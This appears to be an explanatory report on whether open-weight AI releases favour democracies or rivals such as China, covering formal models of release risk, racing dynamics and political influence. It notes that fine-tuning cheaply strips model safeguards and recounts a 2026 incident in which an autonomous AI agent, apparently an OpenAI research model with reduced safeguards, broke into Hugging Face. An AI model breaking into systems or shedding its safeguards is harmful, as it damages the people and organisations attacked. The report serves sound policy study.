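# Whether open-source AI strengthens democracies or their rivals, and who sets the norms for model release

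## What an open release is, and why it became a matter between states

An open-weight AI model is one that anybody can download, run and alter. Its developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and a hospital, a start-up or an army in any country can then use it. Because this includes countries that compete with the developer's own, publishing a model has become a question of foreign policy. Until 2025 the main fear in Washington was that American releases would arm China. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a model called R1 that came close to the best American ones, and Washington also began to fear that much of the world would build on Chinese releases instead. People now argue over whether open release strengthens democracies or their authoritarian rivals, chiefly China, then Russia, Iran and North Korea, and over who sets the norms for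 release. These norms are the shared expectations, in law or in practice, about which models a developer may publish and on what conditions.

### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns text into text through a lot of arithmetic. Its architecture fixes which operations happen and in what order. Its weights, which make up most of its parameters, are the numbers used in those operations, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them or more. Training, which adjusts these numbers until the outputs are good, is expensive. The Paris company Mistral trained its latest flagship for roughly two months on 4,000 Nvidia processors, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk’, a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Anyone who copies the finished weights gets the trained model without paying for the training.

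Developers share models to different degrees. Some models never leave the laboratory. Others, such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini, are closed in the usual sense. Customers send data to the provider's servers and get an answer back, but the model stays under the provider's control (Ferrari 2026, *The best AI you can own is Chinese*). An open-weight release gives outsiders the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel 2025) points out that many "open" releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders can adapt the model but cannot rebuild it.

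Open-source AI has a stricter definition, written by the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. This separate definition for AI requires four freedoms: to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study it, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

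The training data may stay private where nobody can lawfully share it, as with medical records, provided the developer describes it in detail. Some critics think this is too lenient, since nobody can fully reproduce or check a model without all its data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* replies that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche of systems trainable on open data alone. Even the current rule excludes most well-known models. When volunteers tested models against it, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and Elon Musk's Grok failed because of missing components or restrictive legal terms.

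Politicians and companies rarely keep to this usage. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026) called Kimi K3 open-source nine days before its developer, the start-up Moonshot AI, had published any weights. A law or declaration in favour of "open source" may therefore favour models whose training no outsider can examine. Anyone who suspects a political slant in such a model can test its answers and study its weights, but cannot look up which texts the developer included in the training data or left out.

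### What publication changes

In January 2026 a federal judge in New York ordered OpenAI to hand over twenty million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it. Ferrari uses the case to show that users of a closed model lose control of their records, because the provider holds them and the provider or a court decides what happens to them. An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own machines keeps its records, and no foreign company can cut off its access. These two protections are much of the reason a government ministry would want an open-weight model.

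The developer of an open model cannot see who runs it or for what, and cannot withdraw the copies. It also loses control over the model's behaviour, because fine-tuning, which means training the model further on new data, can remove its safeguards. Özcan and colleagues describe the cost and effort of doing so as minimal, and add that users sometimes weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting a model for a harmless purpose. A licence can forbid misuse, but it is hard to enforce. Chinese military researchers allegedly used Meta's models although Meta's terms prohibited it.

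Any lasting limit therefore has to be set before publication. Mistral set aside about three weeks for tests with developers, cybersecurity specialists and government authorities before it released the weights of its 2026 flagship. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3 (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026). The model still had considerable hacking skill. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it performed about as well on three simulated computer networks as a closed Anthropic model from June 2026 (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

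The claim that "anybody can run it" also needs qualifying. Kimi K3's weights are a 1.56-terabyte download (Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). Even when heavily compressed to four bits each, the model's 2.8 trillion parameters fill 1.4 terabytes of memory, about eleven times what the best-equipped of the new AI laptops in Ferrari's account can hold. K3.1 Pro is the same size and has a "mixture-of-experts" design, which uses only some of the parameters at each step, about 104 billion according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). This reduces computation but not memory, because the next step may need any of the others.

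A company or a state with a server room can run the flagship model, while a private person has to pay someone else to host it or use a derivative model, a smaller or altered version of the original. The servers need not be American. TechNode reports that the Chinese electronics company Huawei has announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own AI chips.

Outside hosting also helps explain why a company would give away such an expensive model. Three days after unveiling K3, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, argues that publishing the weights could bring the model to far more users than Moonshot's own machines could serve.

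### From Llama to Kimi K3

The first leader in open models was an American company, Meta, the owner of Facebook. It released its Llama models from 2023 onwards, while Chinese laboratories were scrambling to answer ChatGPT under new American export controls on advanced chips. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) recounts how many of those laboratories began by building on Llama and its architecture. This history is behind the older fear in Washington, which was reasonable because an American company had given its country's main competitor a starting point.

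DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 reversed this situation. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss in market value of any company in American stock market history. Meinhardt and colleagues say R1 appealed to users because it was free to use and adapt, cheap to run and good enough for many jobs, though it was not the best model for every purpose. It also came under the standard, very permissive MIT licence, whereas the licence for DeepSeek's V3, released a month earlier, had restricted large-scale commercial use. R1 put pressure on rivals, and Baidu, whose chief executive had been among China's loudest advocates of closed models, released the weights of its Ernie 4.5 in June 2025.

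OpenAI followed in August 2025 with gpt-oss-120b, but it did not restore an American lead, at least in popularity. By December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories ranked above it on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where users vote between pairs of answers. Meinhardt and colleagues list these rankings alongside scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests of ability, but only three of the Chinese models beat gpt-oss-120b on that index.

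Kimi K3 gave less reason for such doubts. When Moonshot unveiled it in July 2026, it ranked fourth in the world on the same index, behind one Anthropic model and two versions of an OpenAI model. It undercut Washington's comfortable estimate, as described in Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), that the United States was six to twelve months ahead. The day after the unveiling, President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that open-source AI was a "historic opportunity" for all countries. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July.

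Measurements give only weak support to the idea that open models have been steadily catching up with closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached each major open model's score to when the open model's weights became public. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, was 71 days behind. R1 was 130 days behind, K3 was 95, and K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026, was 64. The gap has varied between two and six months for more than two years. There has been more change in who makes the leading open models.

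### The standing in December 2026

Three large open-weight models came out in the last weeks of 2026, one each from China, France and the United States. The scores below come from Amazon (2026), which compared its new model, Ergo, with its competitors. DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 4.0 are public tests of programming and computer work. Ultra Long Horizon is a private Amazon test of very long tasks.

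| Model | Developer | Weights published | Parameters (active at each step) | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Ultra Long Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI, China | 4 November | 2.8 trillion (104 billion) | 77.9 | 63.3 | 13.1 |
| Ergo | Amazon, US | 1 December | 1.1 trillion (55 billion) | 74.2 | 46.2 | 20.5 |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral, France | late October | 1 trillion (49 billion) | 59.1 | 30.1 | 7.5 |
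| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic, US | closed | not public | 75.2 | 65.2 | 72.6 |

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, leads the open models on most public tests and scores above the best closed model on DeepSWE. On 3 December, Raschka put K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier and Ergo, Amazon's first open-weight language model, 177 days behind. That leaves the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one. Ergo beats K3.1 Pro on Amazon's private tests, but those tests draw on Amazon's business, so they may favor its model.

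Mistral instead promotes Large 4 as a foundation for "sovereign AI" and stresses that the model was trained in Europe. The term usually means AI that a state can run, adapt and govern without another state's permission. Mistral also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, but its published comparison used Kimi K3, and the weights of K3.1 Pro came out about a week later.

How far open models trail closed ones depends heavily on the test. On the very long tasks in the table's last column, the closed model scores more than three times as high as any open one, a gap that doesn't show in the first two columns. Estimates of the overall lag also differ. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, calculated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by four months on average since January. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according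 to CAISI evaluation* reports a lag of about eight months for that model, as estimated by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In July CAISI judged another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, similar to an OpenAI model from the previous December.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from whether the tests are public, since developers can prepare their models for tests they know. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private testers often reach Chinese models through outside hosts, and a badly hosted model may look worse than it is. Open models seem to lag closed ones by three months on the best-known tests and perhaps twice that on unfamiliar work. Either way, a state that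 relies on open models gets something close to what the best closed models offered earlier the same year.

### Three meanings of "strengthen"

Whether open release strengthens democracies or their rivals depends on what "strengthens" means, and people in the debate often switch between three meanings.

One question is about capability, or who can now do things that were out of reach before. The answer depends on how much the release adds to what users could already get elsewhere, and the developer's nationality is a poor guide to that. Chinese laboratories learned from Llama, and American developers now learn from Chinese models too. Ferrari notes that Thinking Machines Lab, an American company, released an open-weight model called Inkling in July 2026 and disclosed that some of its training drew on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

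Another concern is political content. A model answers questions about history, government and current events, and its developer chose the data and rules that shape those answers. Running the weights on a server in Frankfurt keeps the user's data out of China, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training. It takes experiments to find out whether a slant survives fine-tuning and whether it changes anyone's opinions.

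The third concerns influence between states. A government that builds its public services on another country's models can keep the model files indefinitely, but it will want the next version, and perhaps the chips and technical help that go with it. If most of the world uses models from one country, that country's release practices may also become the norm elsewhere, even where the law differs. By late 2025, Chinese open models had narrowly overtaken American ones in downloads.

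Any of the three effects can occur without the others. If a French ministry downloaded Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained away whatever it disliked in the answers, and used the result to process tax appeals, France would gain capability and take on little or no Chinese political content, but its civil servants would have a reason to wait for Moonshot's next release. A download count would include the ministry without showing which of these effects followed.

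## Who gains capability from a release: formal models

An army that already runs Kimi K3.1 Pro gains little from the release of a weaker American model, but a hospital without the servers for K3.1 Pro may gain a lot if the American model is small enough for it to run. Several researchers have formalized this comparison, and others have modelled how openness changes the race to build the next AI model. Most of their inputs are guesses, but the formal models are still useful because they show which facts the argument over capability depends on.

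### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. For example, an open model may give accurate information about pathogens that could cause a pandemic, but anyone can already find such information on the internet.

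To assess marginal risk, an analyst names the threat and the likely attacker, describes the risk without open models, describes the existing defences, gathers evidence of extra risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The danger those six describe may still be real, but the studies alone do not show that open models increased it.

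The marginal risk differs a lot between kinds of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found a considerable marginal risk for nonconsensual sexual images, since people can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and run it on a phone. They judged the risk low for discovering software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and nobody had shown that criminals were using open models successfully. That second assessment dates from February 2024 and is now outdated, as AISI's hacking tests of Kimi K3.1 Pro showed. It also assumed that defenders would keep having better tools than attackers.

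The framework leaves out the benefits of a release and the downsides of not releasing, so a developer cannot use it alone to decide what to do. A newer model includes both and treats each group of users separately.

### Whom withholding delays

People often defend withholding a model as a way to gain time. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that it gains time for defenders only if attackers take longer than defenders to find a substitute, meaning another model or route that gives roughly the same capability. A state agency or criminal organisation may be able to steal the weights, buy access through a middleman, use a foreign release, or train its own model on the withheld model's answers (distillation). A small water company or a volunteer who maintains open-source software may have none of these options.

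The model has two main groups, sophisticated adversaries and scattered defenders. While the laboratory withholds its AI model, each group finds a substitute at a random time, adversaries at a constant rate λS and defenders at a constant rate λD. A rate of 0.5 a year means an average wait of two years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), which falls faster when the group's rate λ is higher.

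If λS is greater than λD, adversaries are more likely than defenders to hold a substitute at every moment of the restriction. Commey adds up this difference in likelihood over all future years, giving later years less weight, and the total favours adversaries exactly when λS exceeds λD. In this case, called "access inversion", a restriction meant to give defenders a head start gives one to adversaries.

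Release gives the capability to everybody at once. Some people would have had it by then anyway, and for them release adds nothing. If the capability is worth q to a group, then what release has added by time t is

q × e^(−λt),

the value of the capability times the chance that the group would still be without it. The slower a group is at finding substitutes, the more it gains.

In Commey's baseline, adversaries obtain a substitute for a withheld model at a rate of 0.95 a year and defenders at a rate of 0.70. Suppose first that the capability is worth one unit to each group. After a year of withholding, adversaries have a 61% chance of holding a substitute and defenders a 50% chance. Release would therefore have helped both groups but defenders more, adding an average of 0.50 of a unit to defenders and 0.39 to adversaries.

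If the only change is that adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year, an average wait of five years, their chance of having one after a year falls to 18%. This case combines two rates from the paper but does not appear in it. Release now adds 0.82 of a unit to adversaries and 0.50 to defenders. The same model therefore helps adversaries more, only because they had fewer alternatives.

| Case | λS | λD | Value to adversaries, defenders | Added to adversaries after one year | Added to defenders after one year |
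|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline rates, equal value | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1, 1 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| Slow adversaries (not in the paper) | 0.2 | 0.70 | 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Slow adversaries, quick defenders | 0.2 | 1.5 | 1, 1 | 0.82 | 0.22 |
| Quick adversaries, model far more useful for attack | 2 | 0.5 | 5, 1 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

The last two rows are Commey's own boundary cases. In the last row, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but still gain more from release, because the model is worth five times as much to them.

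The equal values in the first row are a simplification too. In the paper's baseline, the capability is worth 1.10 to adversaries and 0.95 to defenders. With those values, release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders after a year, so the defenders' advantage nearly disappears. Adversaries gain more for roughly the first seven months. Two officials who agreed on every rate could still disagree about a release if one cared about the next six months and the other about the next two years.

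### When release does more good than harm

Whether a release is a good idea depends on more than who gains more capability, so Commey adds two downsides. The first is opportunistic misuse by people who would abuse a model they can easily download but would never steal one. The second is irreversibility, because nobody can recall the copies if something goes badly wrong.

In the simplest version, harm rises in proportion to what adversaries can do. Release gives them the capability on the first day, whatever λS is. Withholding delays them, but the delay is worth less the faster they find substitutes. The case for release therefore improves steadily as λS rises, and there may be one rate at which release and withholding come out equal:

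λS* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

Here ρ is the discount rate on future years, 0.35 in the baseline. θ is the net loss from releasing the model divided by all the harm adversaries would do with it, assuming they would never find a substitute.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefits of release, to defenders and everyone else, offset half the harm adversaries would do. Then θ is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better only if adversaries would otherwise find a substitute within about three years on average. If the benefits offset only a quarter of the harm, θ is 0.75 and release is better only if the average time is less than about a year.

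Opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses count against those benefits. If they are larger than the benefits, θ rises above 1 and there is no threshold, so withholding is better at any λS, even if adversaries already have a substitute. The common political argument that withholding a model is pointless because China already has one as good may be right about China, but it leaves out fraudsters who would only ever use what is free and easy. Conversely, if the benefits are large enough, release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

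Commey then drops the assumption that harm is proportional and compares four policies by computer. The laboratory can keep the model on its own servers, give selected defenders a head start before publishing, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any restrictions. In the baseline case, the head start scores −1.067 on a made-up welfare scale, slightly better than immediate release with safeguards at −1.112. Keeping the model closed scores −1.459, and releasing it with hardly any restrictions scores −1.955.

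Across 2,048 other combinations of inputs, release with safeguards wins 43.6% of the time, the head start 31.3%, closed access 18.3% and nearly unrestricted release 6.8%. Closed access wins in 25.3% of the combinations where adversaries are slowest relative to defenders and in 12.9% of those where they are fastest. The amount of opportunistic misuse makes a bigger difference, with closed access winning in 2.5% of the combinations with the least misuse and 38.2% of those with the most.

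These shares depend on the range Commey chose for each input, so they can't be read as probabilities. Closed access wins 32.3% of the time with wider ranges and 7.7% with narrower ones. The more interesting result is that safeguards do well even though users can easily strip them from open weights. A state will certainly do so, but safeguards are still useful because they stop people who would not bother to remove them. In the baseline, they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by 13%.

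### Can the two groups stand for countries?

Commey does not equate the adversaries with China and the defenders with the democracies, except when considering a hostile state that already has a substitute. Restriction takes nothing away from that state, so the choice depends on whether the help to defenders at home, plus any other benefits, outweighs the extra opportunistic misuse and the irreversible losses.

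China's laboratories make the best open models, so an American company that withheld a model of the same standard would deny China very little. On very long tasks, however, the best closed model is still well ahead of open models. Withholding it may delay China on those tasks, unless China steals it or already has a comparable model that it has not published.

The model's two groups don't map neatly onto countries, because every country has both attackers and defenders. The American government runs offensive cyber operations, and Chinese power companies need protection from hackers, so a gain for "defenders" is partly a gain for China. The model also measures total harm, while governments often care about their lead over a rival. A release that made everyone a little safer but halved the American lead would count as an improvement in the model, even though Washington would see it as a setback.

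A deeper problem is that Commey's model assumes defenders and adversaries find substitutes independently, which, as Commey acknowledges, rules out shocks that hit both at once. But the most likely substitute today is a public release such as Kimi K3, which became available to the Russian army and the smallest Danish water company on the same day. The outcome then depends on how soon each can use it. Moonshot recommends running K3 on at least 64 AI accelerators, the specialised chips that run such models, and an army will usually get those sooner than a water company. When Commey models this delay, immediate release with safeguards is better than a defender-first window only if defenders start using the weights before adversaries do.

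An incident in July 2026 shows that attackers and defenders do not always correspond to rival countries. An autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the company that runs the main public site for sharing models. As Commey recounts, the security team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of the attacker with commercial closed models, but the providers' safeguards flagged the material as an attack and blocked the requests. The team finished the job on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. OpenAI, an American company, later identified the main driver of the break-in as one of its own research models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. The incident shows that defenders can lack access in practice to models they are paying for, though one case cannot show how often this happens.

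### How long a head start lasts

If simultaneous release helps both sides, a developer might give defenders the model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game in which a laboratory chooses how long to keep a new model from attackers, and an attacker and a defender then race to exploit or patch each software flaw. The defender has to find the flaw, write and test a patch, ship it and wait for users to install it, while the attacker needs only to find the flaw and write an exploit, or derive one from the released patch.

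In the simulation, defenders gained almost nothing when both sides got better models at the same time. As the shared model improved from GPT-4o to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34, and the defenders' losses hardly changed. For the upgrade to Mythos Preview, the best policy was to withhold the model from attackers for 24 weeks, which cut the frequency back to 0.27. Landolt and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two sides' models protects defenders much more than the quality of the models does.

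These effect sizes deserve little trust because the success rates came from five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.1. A bigger problem for open-weight policy is that, in the formal model, the attacker has no other supplier and stays one generation behind until the laboratory lets it catch up. But AISI estimated in July 2026 that open models trailed closed ones on hacking tasks by only four to seven months, about as long as the 24-week head start.

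Commey's model has a formula for what this does to a head start. If chosen defenders get their protection in place at a rate μ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that they finish before it ends and before adversaries find a substitute is

μ / (μ + λS) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λS)τ)).

With the baseline rates (μ = 2.5, λS = 0.95), a one-year head start succeeds about 70% of the time. With slow defenders and quick adversaries (μ = 0.5, λS = 4), it succeeds 11% of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise that rate. Mistral's three weeks of testing with outside specialists before it published Large 4 would count as a very short head start, useful only if the specialists fixed problems quickly.

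### Openness and the race to build the next model

All of this assumes the model is already built, but openness may also change what developers build next and how carefully they build it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) argued that if all developers share their code and ideas, they will be more evenly matched near the end of the race to build AI far beyond human ability. A leader needs a comfortable margin to stop for six months to make its system safe, or to accept a safer system that runs more slowly, without risking its lead.

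In the same analysis, openness has the benefit of making it less likely that one small group will control the technology. Whether it favours the existing great powers depends on what is scarce. If everyone has the algorithms and computing power is scarce, the existing powers have the advantage, because computing power tends to follow wealth and governments can partly control it. If the missing piece is one last idea, openness lets a small team add it to everyone else's work and win. Bostrom thought it unclear which would be scarce. Open algorithms would therefore suit the United States best if chips were the bottleneck and it kept its lead in them.

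Bostrom also thought that openness has fewer drawbacks early on, because early ideas will have spread by the final stage anyway. A developer could share at first and close up later. But then its early openness would not commit it to sharing the eventual benefits, and that commitment is one of the main reasons to want openness. The argument was about sharing code and research as they are produced, and it applies only partly to open weights. A competitor who downloads the weights gets a finished model to build on and distil, but often not the data and full code used to make it.

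Researchers disagree about whether rivals are safer knowing more about each other. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman used a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice* (2016) and found that more information about competitors increases the danger. Fudenberg and Koh, in a 2026 model summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), found that hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a careful pace. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026), even safety warnings can have mixed effects, because a company that publishes one confirms a danger but also reveals that it has made progress, which gives its competitors a reason to hurry.

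*How do open AI models affect incentive to race?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a few lines of algebra to argue that, contrary to Bostrom's argument, better open models weaken the incentive to race. A company can charge only for what its closed model does better than a free one. If free models improve, part of the money it spends on an upgrade goes on catching up with them, so the upgrade earns less. That may hold for a company that relies on subscriptions, but it is much less convincing for a government that wants a military lead, or for a company whose investors are betting on its being first.

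### Why those behind give their models away

In *Why Open Source?*, Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026) start from a developer's choice of whether to publish its model. Each player, a company or a country, wants to be as far ahead of its best rival as possible, or as little behind. Publishing brings a player improvements by outsiders, reputation and recruits, but it also lets rivals study the model and build on it. Publishing therefore improves a player's position only if the player gains more from the release than its best rival does.

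Suppose a leader's capability is 100 and a follower's is 80, and each would gain 5 by publishing its own model. The follower would also gain 15 from the leader's model, while the leader would gain only 2 from the follower's. If the leader publishes, its lead shrinks from 20 to 10, so it stays closed. If the follower publishes, the gap shrinks from 20 to 17, so it opens up. This made-up example illustrates the main result, that those who are behind have the most reason to be open.

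This fits the market of late 2026 quite well. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep their best models closed, and the big open releases come from Moonshot, Amazon and Mistral. OpenAI did release gpt-oss, but it is weaker than the company's best model. In *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025), a developer that opens its model gives up some income in exchange for a better reputation. This also favors opening weaker models if they were not earning much, because the developer then loses the least income.

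If the explanation is right, Chinese laboratories may stop publishing their models as they catch up with the leaders, because they will have more to lose by it. Moonshot is getting close on some tests and still published K3.1 Pro, but that model is far behind on very long tasks, so its release is only weak evidence against the explanation.

The model is less useful for judging who *ought* to gain. Mladenovic and colleagues count an outcome as good if it maximises the total scientific progress of all players, and they do not account for misuse. The model also cannot count an ally's progress as a benefit. If an American release helped France catch up with China, the US government might be pleased, but in this model France's progress could only count against the United States or not at all. A release decision that is good for the developer may also be bad for everybody else. Commey notes that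 a company that relies on subscriptions may keep its model closed when release would be better for society, while a company that wants its model to become the standard may publish too readily, because the harm from misuse falls on other people.

### What nobody has measured

None of these models can say who has gained from an actual release, because nobody knows the values to put into them. Commey lists six things that remain unmeasured:

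- how long sophisticated attackers need to get an adequate substitute by any route;
- how long different kinds of defenders need to get one they may legally use, and what it costs them;
- how long defenders take to turn access to a model into protection that is tested and in place;
- how many attackers only an easy public release would enable, and how much harm they would do;
- how much extra defensive work comes from letting more people take part, and whether it is cheaper to turn a model's capability into attack or into protection;
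- how often the safeguards of closed services block legitimate defensive work, how long an exemption takes, and whether defenders can keep sensitive evidence on their own machines.

Several organisations do measure the lag between open and closed models, but it is a poor proxy for the first two. The lag is the time until a comparable model is available to download. A spy agency may have stolen one before then, and a small hospital may not be able to run one until much later.

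Some of the missing data would be fairly easy to collect. Commey suggests recording four dates for every major model: when the developer announced it, when customers could use it online, when the weights came out, and when each kind of user started using it. Kimi K3's weights came out eleven days after the developer announced the model and made it available online. The fourth date would have to come from users, and armies and criminals have strong reasons not to disclose it.

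## How open models might spread political influence: the competing arguments

A model can also spread political influence without arming anybody. When OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it claimed in *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) that American models come with democratic norms, that the country whose models spread furthest shapes global standards, and that AI models are "a form of soft power", meaning influence through attraction and usefulness. It also promised that anyone could run and customise the models on their own machines. Some of these claims conflict, because a model's home country has less hold over users the freer they are to do what they like with it.

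### Models carry their makers' values

A 2024 essay on the website Just Security argues in four steps:

1. Open models will underlie much of the world's critical infrastructure.
2. A model carries the political values of the country it comes from.
3. If Western governments restrict their own developers, the rest of the world will build on Chinese models.
4. Western restrictions would therefore spread "techno-authoritarian" values at the expense of democratic ones.

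The second step has the least support, although it needs the most. Infrastructure is also a poor example of how models spread values, since sorting invoices rarely involves any. Gardels's *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power* reports a better example from Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain and later became chief scientist at Baidu. Ng says a model's answer about what happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989 depends on who made the model, and he compares this influence with that of Hollywood films.

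OpenAI (2025) began using the phrase "democratic AI rails" in May 2025, when it was offering foreign governments data centres and a customised version of ChatGPT, a closed product. By democratic AI it meant that people are free to choose how they use AI, that governments don't use it to amass control, and that companies compete in a free market. This definition doesn't cover the political content of a model's answers, such as those about Tiananmen. In August OpenAI extended the slogan to open weights, which it said would give "swing states" a reason to build on "democratic AI and not autocratic AI". But any government, including a police state, can download the public weights of gpt-oss, and OpenAI then has no way to hold it to any of these conditions.

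Users can also retrain an open model whose answers they dislike, which they cannot do with a closed one. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed*, part of a series for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), gives the example of the AI search company Perplexity, which fine-tuned DeepSeek's R1 to remove the censorship that the Chinese government requires. How well this works depends partly on when the developer introduced the censorship. A model that learned about a massacre and was later trained not to discuss it still contains knowledge that can be recovered, but there is much less to recover if the developer removed the massacre from the original training data. The argument about values therefore applies mainly to people who use an open model unchanged, as most users probably do.

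The computer scientist Kai-Fu Lee told Gardels that every culture censors its models. They may suppress criticism of the Party in China, sensitive speech about race and gender in the West, and blasphemy in the Islamic world. Lee accepts the second step of the argument and denies only that Western models are neutral. But he does not address the fact that the state does the censoring in China, while the pressure in the West is cultural, and a developer in Paris who dislikes it can publish a model that ignores it.

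Some American AI leaders worry less about slanted answers than about China planting something harmful in models that others build on. In 2025, the researcher Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Making the U.S. the home for open-source AI* that there was "absolutely no evidence of this to date".

The argument about values would be stronger if Chinese and American models differed on a wide range of political questions, and if the differences survived fine-tuning for ordinary jobs and changed what users believe. It would be much weaker if the slant appeared only on a few subjects that Beijing treats as sensitive, because most of what people use models for doesn't involve those subjects.

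### Free models make users depend on the giver

Open models can also spread influence without any political slant. Writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), Enrique Dans warns that a country can download a Chinese model for free and still end up depending on Chinese chips, cloud services, updates and security systems. Dans thinks such dependence is effective because each purchase looks sensible at the time, so nobody has to force the country to buy. China can then set standards and, if relations sour, withhold products and services the country relies on.

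Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* uses the same reasoning to advise Washington. It argues that most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a leading model, so they will adapt open ones to their own languages and laws. The country that supplies those models will have lasting influence over security, standards and trust. If the United States restricted its own releases, it would give that influence to China.

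The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes the Chinese approach as a bid for leadership through "ubiquitous adoption and iteration", but leaves open whether China preferred this approach or had little choice. The motive makes little difference to users. A ministry could come to rely on Moonshot's Kimi even if Moonshot publishes it only to win customers.

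People who make this argument often cite Linux, the free operating system. OpenAI compares open models to it because every improvement one developer makes helps all the others. *Model Panic*, from the American think tank R Street Institute, notes that Linux runs more than 96% of the world's top million servers and all of its 500 fastest supercomputers. These figures are good evidence that free technology can become the standard. But a Finnish student started Linux, and Finland has gained no visible power over the Chinese supercomputers that run it, so Linux is poor evidence that a technology's country of origin controls its users.

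However, models may create more dependence than Linux did. Programmers anywhere can rewrite Linux because they have all of its source code, but someone with only a model's weights has to wait for the developer to train the next version.

How much this matters depends on how easily users can switch models. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* cites data from Cursor, a programming tool that offers models from many companies, showing that the most popular model changed nearly every month in 2025. This suggests that users did not depend strongly on any one model. But Cursor users can switch by picking another model from a menu, while a tax office that has fine-tuned a model on its own records, tested it and trained its staff would have to repeat much of that work.

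Grogan (2026) adds in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that a government holding a model's weights is safe from a supplier's change of policy. In the clearest recent case of a cut-off, in June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls against two closed American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both went offline worldwide for 18 days, according to R Street Institute. Ng says the episode pushed many governments towards open weights. But holding the weights secures access only to the version a government already has. Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models, which would affect countries waiting for the next release.

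Showing dependence would require evidence that users stayed with a Chinese supplier after a better or cheaper option became available, or that they bought Chinese chips because they had chosen a Chinese model. A ministry that runs the Chinese model Kimi on Nvidia processors in an Amazon data centre depends on the United States at least as much as on China.

### Giving models away earns goodwill

Owen Daniels and Hanna Dohmen, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), think China could also gain influence by earning gratitude. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, quoted in PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*, they argued that Chinese open models could "win international goodwill and position China as an AI benefactor" in developing countries. The United States would lose leverage in technology diplomacy as a result. Daniels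 added in *China’s Soft Power Tools and Whether They Work* (2025) that, according to polls, developing countries are more optimistic about AI than rich ones, so China would be offering its models to people who want them.

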